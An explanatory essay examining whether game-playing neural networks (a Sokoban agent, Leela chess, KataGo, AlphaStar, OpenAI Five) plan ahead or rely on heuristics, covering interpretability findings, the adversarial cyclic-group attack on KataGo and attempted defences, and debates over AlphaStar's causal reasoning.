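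Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the planning method from the weights of the same network. The network stores 96 values for each square, and 59 of them represent parts of a plan. A high value in one of these, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a route in roughly four stages:

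1. Some filters respond to boxes, targets and the player by raising the values around them.
2. Other filters extend a route by one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. The filters for turning a corner are weaker, so a route mostly turns only when it cannot continue straight.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same filters spread these back along a blocked route and erase it, which lets an alternative take over.
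4. Where two routes conflict, the values for different directions suppress one another until only the strongest remains.

The team tested parts of this account directly. When they prevented the 59 plan values from carrying over information from earlier steps, the program's success fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 values reduced it by 10.5 percent. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between the values for "down" and "right" left both routes active, as the fourth stage predicts. The team also found the main mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

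The network calculates where a push would take a box, removes routes that cannot work, and chooses between those that remain. Unlike a textbook search, it does not compare the lengths of complete routes, and it tends to choose whichever route connects a box to a target first. This is usually the shorter one, but Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of the mechanism to make the network take the longer of two routes. The network learned this method from rewards alone, so training can produce look-ahead without a built-in planner.

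Sokoban is a favourable case, though. Each push moves a box by one square, there is no opponent, and the network's layout matches the grid of the maze. Bush and colleagues note that nobody has shown that a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any kind of environment.

### Look-ahead or a bundle of heuristics

Nobody has explained Leela's network in this much detail, so a different interpretation is still possible. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer p.b., argues that the findings of Jenner and colleagues are completely consistent with a network that recognizes patterns several moves long. Such patterns include where certain pieces will need to be able to go later.

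The main experiments would give similar results even if the network recognized the whole combination at once and never worked through it move by move. In the puzzle with the knight on g6, for example, the network might have learned that this sacrifice works when a pawn has to recapture and a rook can reach h4. It would then have to check h4, so patching that square would make it less confident, a probe could read the square from its activations, and some attention head would have to pass the information from h4 to g6.

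The lack of any clear effect from the opponent's reply fits this interpretation well. Cruz's finding that one head works in similar ways at different distances fits it less well, because it suggests the network uses the same parts for short and long lines. The heads that follow piece movements could belong to either mechanism, since matching a stored pattern also requires checking where a rook can go.

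A bundle of heuristics (rules of thumb that work in many cases) could produce such strong play. Sandmann and colleagues point to research by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general method. Good answers in a task that seems to require an algorithm therefore don't prove that a network has learned one.

The Sokoban network also shows that look-ahead can be built from simple heuristics. Each of its filters matches very simple patterns in a few neighbouring squares. By applying these filters repeatedly, the network computes consequences many steps away. The important question is whether a network can correctly combine small steps into sequences it never encountered in training, or must learn each kind of sequence as a unit.

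One test would be to train a chess network on games, leaving out every position where one particular tactic leads into another. The network would still see each tactic separately. A network that works through moves one at a time should often find the combination anyway, while one that relies on stored multi-move patterns should mostly miss it. Cruz suggests a similar test with slightly altered rules. A network could learn from simple examples how a new piece moves, and researchers could then check whether it finds combinations that depend on that piece several moves later.

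Researchers could also look for a representation of the future position itself. If the network calculates the line that follows the knight sacrifice, it should represent the pawn as having left its original square. Changing those activations to represent a different reply should then change the network's evaluation of the sacrifice in the way the rules of chess require. A network that only matched a stored pattern would not need to represent the position after the reply.

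The Sokoban network has passed a test of this general kind. It trained only on 10 × 10 levels, but Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by making the filters that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. This could not have worked if the network had only stored complete routes from small levels. There is strong evidence that Leela's network uses information about future moves, but no one has yet run a comparable test on it, so it remains uncertain whether the network works those moves out step by step.

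## Go positions where superhuman programs fail

In 2022, researchers found a type of Go position that KataGo, a superhuman open-source program, misjudges so badly that a strong amateur can beat it. These mistakes are further evidence about how KataGo chooses moves.

### Liberties and cyclic groups

A group's liberties are the empty points next to it, and the group is captured when the opponent fills them all. A single stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two stones side by side have six. When two opposing groups have trapped each other, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and the group with fewer usually dies. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent cannot fill either one while the other is open.

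Most groups are lines of stones, often with branches, but a cyclic group forms a ring. Small rings are common because the stones around an eye often form one. Large rings are rare. David Wu, KataGo's creator, estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt come up in fewer than one in 1,000 games.

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the website of the researchers who found the weakness, describes how to exploit it. The attacker builds a group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere until it is too late.

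### A program trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained the first program to use this attack. Its training resembled KataGo's self-play, except that its opponent was a copy of KataGo with fixed weights. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team could run that network on any position but did not use its weights directly.

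The attacking program began with random weights and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength. The team therefore started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

The first attacker they trained won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while behind under the scoring rules in use. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. A new attacker trained against the protected version learned the cyclic attack.

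The cyclic attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits (rounds of tree search) per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker won less often when KataGo searched more, but it still won 72 percent of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

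In most of its losses, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for much of the game. This estimate often fell sharply only one move before the attacker captured the ring.

KataGo beats professionals and the attacker beats KataGo, but amateurs beat the attacker. No set of Elo ratings could describe all three results, so the attacker must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

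Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it without computer help. Pelrine won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server, and also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. A professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine was the amateur whose wins Marcus wrote about in 2023.

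Other people have used the attack to beat the strong Go programs ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. The weakness therefore exists in more than one network, and exploiting it does not require repeating a memorized sequence of moves.

### Three attempts to fix the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions with cyclic groups, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others.

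After training on the extra positions, the December 2023 version of KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But when the researchers retrained the attacker against that version, its win rate rose to 92 percent. The retraining took only 8 percent as much computation as the defence. The attacker still used a ring, with small changes in how it built the position.

For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. They then trained a new attacker with less than 5 percent of the defended program's computation. This attacker won 81 percent of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move.

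The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's filters, like AlphaGo's, combine information from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that this might cause the problem. The researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly. The program reached the level of top humans, but a retrained attacker won 78 percent of games against it. The original attacker, which had never trained against the new program, won 2.5 percent of games when the program used 512 visits.

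The success of each attack also depended on how much the defending program searched:

| Defending program | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 65,536 | 27 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | From the ninth round | 65,536 | 42 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh | 512 | 81 |
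| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh | 4,096 | 4 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78 |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. The fresh attacker became almost useless once KataGo searched eight times as much, and no attacker in the table did as well as the original had against the undefended program at 4,096 visits. But for every defence, some attacker still won at least four games in ten at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a much larger variety of attacks might work. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed, since finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them.

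They also found an unrelated weakness, which the gift attack exploits. Most Go rule sets forbid moves that recreate an earlier whole-board position. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back, but this rule forbids the recapture, so a group of the attacker's stones that should have died survives. The attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

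The network receives information about which moves the repetition rule forbids. Wu found that its outputs in these positions did not vary with the version of the rule in force. The rule hardly ever affects the best move, so the network had probably learned to ignore it in this shape.

The gift attack depends on an error only two or three moves deep, which search can correct fairly easily. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that Pelrine carried it out against KataGo at one visit per move but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. Pelrine beat the same network at 4,096 visits with the cyclic attack.

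KataGo has continued to train since these tests, and its training site announced a very strong new large network in April 2026. It is unclear whether a newly trained attacker could also beat that network.

### Wu's explanation

In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu suggested that the networks have learned a way of counting liberties and eyes that fails when a group forms a ring. In KataGo's network, information travels mainly from each point to its neighbours, one step per layer. The network could count a group's liberties simply by passing running totals from stone to stone.

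Suppose that stone *i* touches *ℓ*ᵢ liberties, and that each liberty touches only one stone of the group. In each layer, every stone takes the total that its neighbour on one side sent in the layer before, adds its own liberties, and sends the result to its neighbour on the other side:

*c*ᵢ(*t*) = *ℓ*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ₋₁(*t* − 1)

Here *t* is the number of layers so far, and all totals start at zero. Stones also pass totals in the opposite direction in the same way. Each stone then estimates the group's liberties by adding its own liberties to the two totals it has received.

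In a line of 16 stones with four liberties, the totals stop growing once they have travelled the length of the line, because no more counts can arrive from beyond the ends. Every stone gets the correct total of four.

Suppose that the 16 stones form a ring, again with four liberties. After 16 layers, the totals have gone all the way round in both directions. A stone that touches no liberties has received four from each side, so its count is eight, and after 32 layers its count is 16. An enemy group with six liberties should win a race against this ring, but a count of eight or 16 makes the ring look safe.

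The method would also work on branching groups, as long as no branch led back to an earlier stone. To handle rings correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted, which takes more of its capacity. Wu estimates that the simple method works for more than 99.9 percent of the data from natural games, so training would put little pressure on the network to learn the harder one.

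This explanation is a conjecture. Wu calls it oversimplified but has put the probability that the general idea is right at more than 70 percent. Nobody has found such a counting procedure inside the network.

Wu took positions that KataGo misjudged and edited them so that the surrounding stones no longer formed a connected ring, while the enemy group inside stayed surrounded. KataGo then judged them correctly. This is the best evidence that the error depends on the ring itself, and not just on having one group inside another or a complicated race for liberties. Wu also found that ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, whose networks trained independently, had great trouble with the same kind of position.

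Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error inside KataGo. They compared the network's activations for a position with a ring and for the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few sets differed sharply in layer 26. The same sets also changed in a version of KataGo that had trained on cyclic positions. This suggests they are involved in judging rings, but does not show that they count liberties.

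The vision transformer's losses are a problem for part of Wu's explanation, because a transformer has the same weakness even though it does not need to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. It could still have learned a faulty shortcut because large rings were rare in its training, as another part of Wu's explanation holds. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays opponents like itself may never have to defend a ring against a serious attack.

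Researchers could test the counting idea more directly by training a probe to predict a group's number of liberties from KataGo's activations. If Wu is right, the probe should be accurate for lines and branches but overestimate the liberties of large rings, and those estimates should rise in later layers.

### A faulty procedure or pattern matching

KataGo plays well in new positions as long as they contain no large ring of stones, and one change to the surrounding stones can correct its evaluation. An error that follows one geometric feature across many different boards must come from a general way of evaluating groups. A lookup table could not fail in this way, because it would have no answer for any new position, with or without a ring.

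It is harder to tell whether KataGo has a flawed counting procedure or is interpolating from similar groups in its training. An interpolating network would also misjudge rings, because almost none of the large groups it had practised on were rings, and a ring might resemble groups that turned out to be safe.

The effects of retraining are some evidence for interpolation. Retrained versions of the network still failed when the ring was larger or the enemy stones inside it had a different shape, although these differences hardly change how difficult the attack is for a human player to stop. If the network had a general procedure that lacked only a check for rings, learning that check should have protected it against rings of every kind. Tseng and colleagues conclude that, even after many examples, the programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily.

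This evidence is not decisive, because a neural network cannot add a check in one place, as a programmer would. Each of KataGo's layers has its own weights, so the network might have to learn separately how to handle rings that take different numbers of layers to trace. Fights over rings also vary in the number of eyes, liberties and surrounding groups. Even a network that counts liberties step by step could therefore need many separate corrections.

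Under either interpretation, KataGo as a whole is not strictly a pattern matcher, because it also searches ahead in the games it loses. But the search relies on the same network, so if the network rates the ring as safe in every position, searching further ahead does not help until the search reaches the capture.

### The comparison with optical illusions

A strange blind spot does not by itself show that a system lacks a general ability, because people make systematic errors too. In some optical illusions, two equal lines seem to have different lengths even to a person who has just measured them, but this does not mean that the person cannot judge lengths at all. Tseng and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, which found that subtle changes to images, designed to mislead neural networks, also influence human perception.

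But someone who knows about an illusion can measure the lines and trust the measurement. A player can also explain the cyclic attack to a novice, who can then defend against it. KataGo has no comparable way to correct itself during a match. Its weights stay the same, so the attack can work again in the next game. Even long retraining has not protected it from variations of the attack.

The comparison is also unfair to KataGo in one respect. The attacker could practise for as long as it needed against an opponent that never adapted, and could find out how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Nobody can do this to a human professional, so nobody knows how many similar weaknesses people have.

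### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one. He used orthodox play, but with a two-stone handicap, meaning that he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move.

The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game plus a final allowance of 30 seconds, while KataGo, running on four graphics cards, had 20 seconds per move, according to the Korean news report *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승* (이, 2026). KataGo also had to stop computing during Shin's turns, according to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026).

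Shin lost the first game after KataGo opened with unexpected moves. In the second, he chose a long, standard opening sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points. In the third, he avoided fights, built up territory and won by 11.5 points.

羊城晚报 values the handicap at about 17 points. By that measure, KataGo gained about 12 points on Shin in the second game and about five in the third, so it may have played better than he did in both. The comparison is rough, because a player who is ahead often gives up a few points to stay safe.

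The result was still a surprise. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) cites a Korean newspaper's comment that KataGo had previously dominated professionals even when it gave them two stones. But some headlines, including PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, left out the handicap and made it sound as though Shin had won on equal terms.

Shin's match suggests that the gap between KataGo and the best human is smaller than many people thought. It is weak evidence of how KataGo chooses its moves, since any program, whatever its method, could fail to make up a large deficit against a player this good. Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, gave KataGo nine stones and won by exploiting a specific error in its judgement.

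## Strategy and causal reasoning in StarCraft II and Dota 2

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five do not use tree search while they play. At each step, a network combines the current situation with a memory of the game so far and produces an action, so any reasoning about strategy has to happen inside the network. KataGo's trouble with rings is one reason to doubt that it does, since a program that practises against itself may respond badly to a plan that none of its practice opponents tried.

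### How DeepMind trained AlphaStar

AlphaStar began with imitation learning. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained its network to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games from the top 22 percent of players, then trained it further on 16,000 games won by players in roughly the top 0.1 percent. Most of the time, the network also received a summary of the player's strategy, including the first 20 units and buildings in order. The researchers could later make the network try different strategies by giving it different summaries.

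AlphaStar then improved through reinforcement learning. Ordinary self-play works badly in StarCraft because strategies beat one another in a cycle. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where a program that always learns to beat its latest version moves from rock to paper to scissors and back.

To avoid going in circles, the researchers set up a league. It stored frozen copies of agents (trained versions of the program) from earlier in training, almost 900 by the end. Twelve agents trained in the league for 44 days, all starting from the imitation network:

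- Three main agents, one for each race, tried to beat every other agent.
- Three main exploiters tried to beat the main agents, in order to expose their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that would beat the league as a whole.

When a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70 percent of games, or reached its time limit, the league stored a copy of it. The league then reset the exploiter to its original weights and trained it to find another weakness, while the main agents trained against the stored copy.

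Main agents played about half their games against stored agents, and met the difficult ones most often. If agent *A* beats opponent *B* with probability *x*_B, the probability of choosing *B* was

P(*B*) = (1 − *x*_B)^*p* / Σ_C (1 − *x*_C)^*p*

where the sum runs over all stored opponents *C*, and a larger *p* favours difficult opponents more strongly. If *p* is 2, for example, an opponent that *A* beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one that *A* beats 90 percent of the time. A rare strategy that still works against *A* therefore keeps coming up until *A* learns to beat it.

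On the official server, the imitation-only version of AlphaStar averaged 3,699 on the game's rating scale, above 84 percent of players. The final agents reached 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, and won 61 of their 90 games. By the game's rating formula, the imitation-only version would win fewer than one in 50,000 games against the final one, though nobody could check a gap that large directly.

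### How much AlphaStar depended on human games

Vinyals and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the method missing. To save computation, they used one map and one race, Protoss, and trained for a shorter time. Each row of the table adds something to the row above, except the second, which is imitation without reinforcement learning.

| Training method | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
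| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| Plus a penalty for departing from the imitation network | 1,400 |
| Plus summaries of human strategies | 1,540 |
| Plus main exploiters | 1,693 |
| Plus league exploiters | 1,824 |

A bot that never acts has a rating of zero on this scale. Leads probably mean less here than in ordinary Elo, because the paper's rating formula uses *e* where the usual one uses 10. The version without human data finished well below the game's built-in "very easy" opponent, which was rated 418. Reinforcement learning that started from the imitation network added only 84 points to that network's rating until the researchers also trained the agent to keep playing somewhat like a human.

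Vinyals and colleagues explain why with the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries air units, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so training makes it less likely to build them. It would have to find a long sequence of good actions by chance before air units helped it win. A person can skip most of this by working out in advance what air units would be good for.

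Self-play alone produced a workable range of strategies for AlphaGo Zero in Go, but not for AlphaStar in this experiment. AlphaStar's strategies were largely human ones that the league selected and refined. Longer training might have reduced the need for human games.

### How OpenAI trained OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five had no human games to imitate. According to OpenAI (2019), it gained about 45,000 years of Dota 2 experience over ten months. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the latest version played itself in 80 percent of training games and older versions in the rest. The researchers randomized the heroes and some other conditions to make the games more varied.

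The programmers also helped the program in other ways. They used their own knowledge of the game to reward it for useful steps, such as collecting resources and killing enemies, as well as for winning. Hand-written scripts decided the order in which heroes bought items. The program could use only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and could not use items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI had tried to train it with up to 25 heroes, but it learned the new ones too slowly to reach professional level before the match against the world champions.

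OpenAI Five's only search procedure ran before the game started, when teams take turns choosing heroes. A separate drafting program used minimax to pick OpenAI Five's heroes. This was possible because 17 heroes make only 4.9 million pairs of teams, so the researchers could use the network to estimate in advance its chance of winning with each pair.

Training did teach OpenAI Five to take actions that pay off much later. A reward that arrives *n* steps in the future counts for *γ*ⁿ of its value, where *γ* is slightly below 1. Berner and colleagues measure how far ahead rewards matter with the horizon

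*H* = *T* / (1 − *γ*)

where *T* is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds. They took an agent that had trained with a horizon of three minutes and continued its training with longer ones. Its results improved up to the longest horizons they tried, between six and 12 minutes. An agent could benefit in this way without predicting anything during a match, however, because an action that often paid off in training can become a habit.

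### Signs of plans in OpenAI Five

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) looked for plans by training small networks to predict later events from OpenAI Five's internal memory. One network predicted whether a hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy building. In the first game against the world champions, its prediction rose as two heroes attacked a tower and dropped to zero when the opponents chased them away. The researchers report signs that the program planned for such goals minutes before carrying them out.

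These small networks are probes, like the ones researchers used on chess and Sokoban networks, and they have the same limitation. Healthy heroes walking toward a weak tower will probably attack it, so a probe could predict the attack even if OpenAI Five had no plan. In Sokoban, researchers also changed the plan inside the network, and the program then took a different route. Researchers could try something similar with OpenAI Five by changing its apparent target and checking whether the heroes go to a different tower.

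### How teams beat OpenAI Five

After the match against the champions, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days to find out whether people could exploit it. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4 percent. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team abandoned the game, usually because it was losing. Excluding those games, OpenAI Five won 99.0 percent.

Only 29 of the 3,193 teams won a game against OpenAI Five. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team accounted for ten of the program's 42 losses. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how this team won ten games in a row with one strategy. Its players spread out, avoided large fights and attacked buildings in different places. They escaped by becoming invisible, which the program handled badly. They also killed the computer-controlled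 soldiers that march with each side, because buildings are much harder to damage without them nearby. The program was slow to defend its main building once it was exposed.

Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, said in GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that human-programmed bots suffer from. This seems fair, since the players who beat OpenAI's bot were, on average, rated far above ordinary players. But a strategy that works ten times in a row exposes a repeatable weakness, even if it takes skill to carry out.

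The ten losses are poor evidence about reasoning, though. OpenAI Five's weights did not change during the event, and its memory covered only the current game, so it treated the strategy as new in every game. The losses show that it could not learn from one game to the next, but its poor defence of an exposed main building is more relevant to whether it could work out a response during a game.

In training, copies of the same network had always controlled all five heroes on a team, but OpenAI Five could also play alongside human teammates without further training. In a tweet that Packt Hub (2019) reproduced, Brockman compared the program to an insect, saying that its instincts could handle even unexpected things but that it "can't quickly adapt to pick up new skills".

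### The argument that AlphaStar lacks causal reasoning

orthonormal's post *AlphaStar* argues in four steps that AlphaStar lacks causal reasoning, the ability to work out what would happen if it acted differently:

1. A person can think, "If I did X, they could do Y, so I should do something else." The league reaches the same result by having agents play X and lose to agents that play Y, until training removes X.
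2. This covers only strategies that some agent actually tries. Exploring as many as humans do could take more computation than even DeepMind could afford.
3. AlphaStar therefore has no decent response to strategies that the league did not produce, and it is bad at changing its plans according to what it finds out about the opponent.
4. So AlphaStar lacks causal reasoning. Known forms of reinforcement learning could at best produce a program that behaves as if it had reasoned.

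The first step describes the training fairly well. When DeepMind first announced *AlphaStar* in January 2019, it reported that early agents favoured risky surprise attacks, such as building cannons close to the enemy base, and that the league discarded these as training went on. The agents did not need to understand why the attacks had stopped working.

But the fourth step, about what the finished network computes, does not follow from the first, which is about how training changes a network. Training in Sokoban also just made successful behaviour more likely, yet it produced a network that calculates where a push will take a box. One commenter on the post noted that evolution, which does not reason either, eventually produced people who do. The argument therefore depends on the third step, a claim about how AlphaStar plays.

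### What the recorded games show

orthonormal's main evidence is AlphaStar's placement of buildings. The position of any one building hardly matters, but the layout as a whole determines how easily units can move and how well a base can withstand an attack. In one game, AlphaStar trapped its own new units behind its factories. It was playing Terran, whose factories can lift off the ground and move. Instead of doing that, AlphaStar destroyed one of the factories and began to rebuild it in the same place before the units could get out.

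A reader tracked down the recording and found that the mid-training version, not the final one, had made the mistake. That version was already in the top 0.5 percent of players, so the example still shows that a very strong program can make such a mistake. It is weaker evidence about the final agents, and the same reader exchange produced no similar example from any of them.

Another commenter described a similar failure with walls. Human Terran players often block the entrance to their base with buildings that they can raise or lower. AlphaStar put these buildings near the entrance but left gaps, and raised them after the enemy had already run through. It had apparently learned to build and raise walls as good players do, but not that a wall has to keep the enemy out.

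This failure may come from imitation more than from the league. Training penalized AlphaStar whenever its choices departed from those of the imitation network, which encouraged it to build human-looking walls whether or not they worked. A version trained without the penalty might build better walls or none at all.

*Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) gives more examples from the 90 recorded games of the final agents. In one, the opponent defended with Lurkers, units that are invisible unless the other player has a detector. AlphaStar's army advanced and retreated for several minutes while the Lurkers kept attacking it. AlphaStar could have built a detector but did not. In another game, the opponent's workers blocked a unit's path to a cannon, and AlphaStar kept ordering the unit to attack the cannon when it needed to attack the workers first.

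These are the best examples for orthonormal's side, since a player who knows the rules could deduce the right action in a few seconds. However, Liu was looking for failures and does not estimate how often AlphaStar handled similar problems correctly. Liu also infers from AlphaStar's lack of tree search that it does not plan, but this does not follow, because networks can learn to look ahead internally.

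The evidence about AlphaStar's scouting is mixed. Players usually scout the opponent's buildings to learn which units are coming, then prepare a counter. According to orthonormal, AlphaStar did little of this. A commenter agreed that it looked only at approaching units, but withdrew the claim after two AlphaStar team members showed examples of it checking for particular buildings early in the game. The team members also said that it was worse at scouting than at other things.

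orthonormal's claim about Zerg has two parts. One is that AlphaStar's Zerg agent, which needs to react to the opponent more than the others do, had settled for predictable early attacks. Liu's count supports this. In 93.3 percent of its games, the Zerg agent built a second base and then attacked with the same type of unit.

The results on the official server do not clearly support the other part of the claim, that AlphaStar's Protoss and Terran agents were weaker against human Zerg players because they had never practised against a Zerg that played for the late game. The Protoss agent won 10 of 12 games against Zerg players, which gives a rating of 6,297, slightly above its overall rating. The Terran agent won 10 of 15, for a rating of 5,971, slightly below its overall rating. There were too few games to say more.

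Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar's response to unfamiliar opponents more systematically. They trained agents to follow 17 chosen strategies, such as an early cannon attack, and kept these agents out of the league. The main agents did better against them as training went on, which shows that what the main agents learned in the league also helped against new opponents. But the strategies themselves were probably not new, because AlphaStar had learned from nearly a million human games, and cannon attacks had been common in an earlier league. The test therefore has little bearing on the third step of orthonormal's argument.

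### Could training find causal reasoning?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, was the commenter who pointed to the policy networks of Go programs and suggested that training could produce causal reasoning. He expected this to take a lot of computation, and guessed that a network would need between a trillion and a quadrillion weights to compete with a human, far more than the 55 million AlphaStar uses when it plays.

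The reply weakens orthonormal's fourth step, the claim that known methods could never produce real causal reasoning, and orthonormal conceded that they might in principle. But the reply does not show that AlphaStar does any real causal reasoning.

Others argued that the comparison with Go was unfair. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the results of tree searches, so it benefited from many lines of play that never occurred in a game. AlphaStar did not learn from search in this way. In reply, one commenter estimated that search made training perhaps ten times faster without changing what a network could learn, and suggested that a network could also learn from people who look ahead in their heads.

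Using search in training reduces the problem of unfamiliar strategies but doesn't remove it. Another commenter objected that search prepares a program for tricks that serious players never try, because it explores them and finds the answers. But AlphaGo Zero trained only on positions that came up in its games, and used search only to choose better moves in them. KataGo also trained with search, and it still misjudges large rings of stones.

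### Later matches

Soon after orthonormal's post, AlphaStar beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, four games to one. orthonormal withdrew the suspicion that DeepMind was giving up on reaching the top, but thought the games supported the rest of the argument. AlphaStar still left holes between its buildings. In the game it lost, it kept building units that are good against an early Zerg attack even after Serral had switched to powerful late-game units that destroyed them.

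That loss fits the third step well. AlphaStar could see its army losing and could have built something else. If its practice opponents rarely reached the late game with Zerg, it would have had little chance to learn what to do at that stage.

A streamer who played AlphaStar at the same event won seven games and lost three. A commenter who had watched the games said the streamer had largely figured the program out by the end, and guessed that he could win more than 90 percent of another hundred games. Serral's result and the streamer's are hard to compare because neither played on his own equipment or had time to warm up, and five and ten games are small samples. Together, they suggest that AlphaStar's results depended heavily on whether the opponent found a weakness and kept using it. AlphaStar's ranking on the official server could not show this because it played there anonymously, and Vinyals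 and colleagues acknowledge that those games do not directly measure how well it performs against an opponent who plays it repeatedly.

Like OpenAI Five's human opponents, the streamer had an advantage partly because he could learn between games and the program could not. A fairer test of reasoning would count only the first time a player used each strategy.

### Speed and precision

A StarCraft player can make up for poor strategy with fast and accurate control of units, so AlphaStar's wins may be misleading about how well it thinks. In its January 2019 announcement, DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had beaten the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz through better decisions, since it averaged fewer actions per minute (the usual measure of speed) than he did.

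In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2019) found this comparison misleading. In the second game, MaNa averaged 270 actions per minute and AlphaStar 180. But MaNa was fastest early on, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar was fastest in battle, when each action counted. Over five seconds of fighting, professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute, but AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but that this was harder to prove than many critics thought.

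DeepMind later added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either professional's. It set stricter limits for the version that reached Grandmaster, which could take at most 22 actions in five seconds and had to move a camera to see enemy units in full detail. Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project, said AlphaStar's control no longer felt superhuman.

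Liu argues that the new limits still favoured AlphaStar. In the Protoss games, it took fewer actions per minute than its opponents (200 to 247) but more effective ones (182 to 154), because people make many clicks that change nothing. Excluding camera movements, it took 124 effective actions per minute to their 78. AlphaStar also selected units directly from a list, so it could not click on the wrong one in a crowd and spent no time moving a mouse. But Vinyals and colleagues report that its fastest bursts of actions were well below those of human players.

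In DeepMind's shortened experiments, AlphaStar performed almost as well with half the permitted number of actions, falling from 1,540 to 1,536 Elo. With a tenth, it fell to 1,145. The number of actions was therefore not decisive near the limit DeepMind chose. But AlphaStar's opponents in this test were other programs with the same perfect aim, so the result does not show how much precision helped it against people.

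Removing the limit made AlphaStar weaker, at 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the program may then have spent more of its training refining its control of units and less learning different strategies. If so, speed can lead observers to underestimate what reinforcement learning can achieve, as well as to overestimate AlphaStar's grasp of strategy. A program that wins most battles through control gets little reward for learning to scout or build sensible walls, and may do these things badly even if the same training method could have taught them.

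### How to separate learned responses from reasoning

Most of the time, a league-trained agent with a stored response to every common strategy would play like an agent that works out its responses. The two should differ when the right response follows from rules already available to both agents but was never needed against an opponent in training.

One such test could use Lurkers. StarCraft has other invisible attackers, including the Protoss Dark Templar. Researchers could remove every game with Lurkers from the human recordings and the league, but keep the games with Dark Templars and detectors. They could then check whether the program builds a detector the first time Lurkers attack it. If it had learned only how to respond to Dark Templars, it should fail. Mészáros and colleagues used the same approach in chess.

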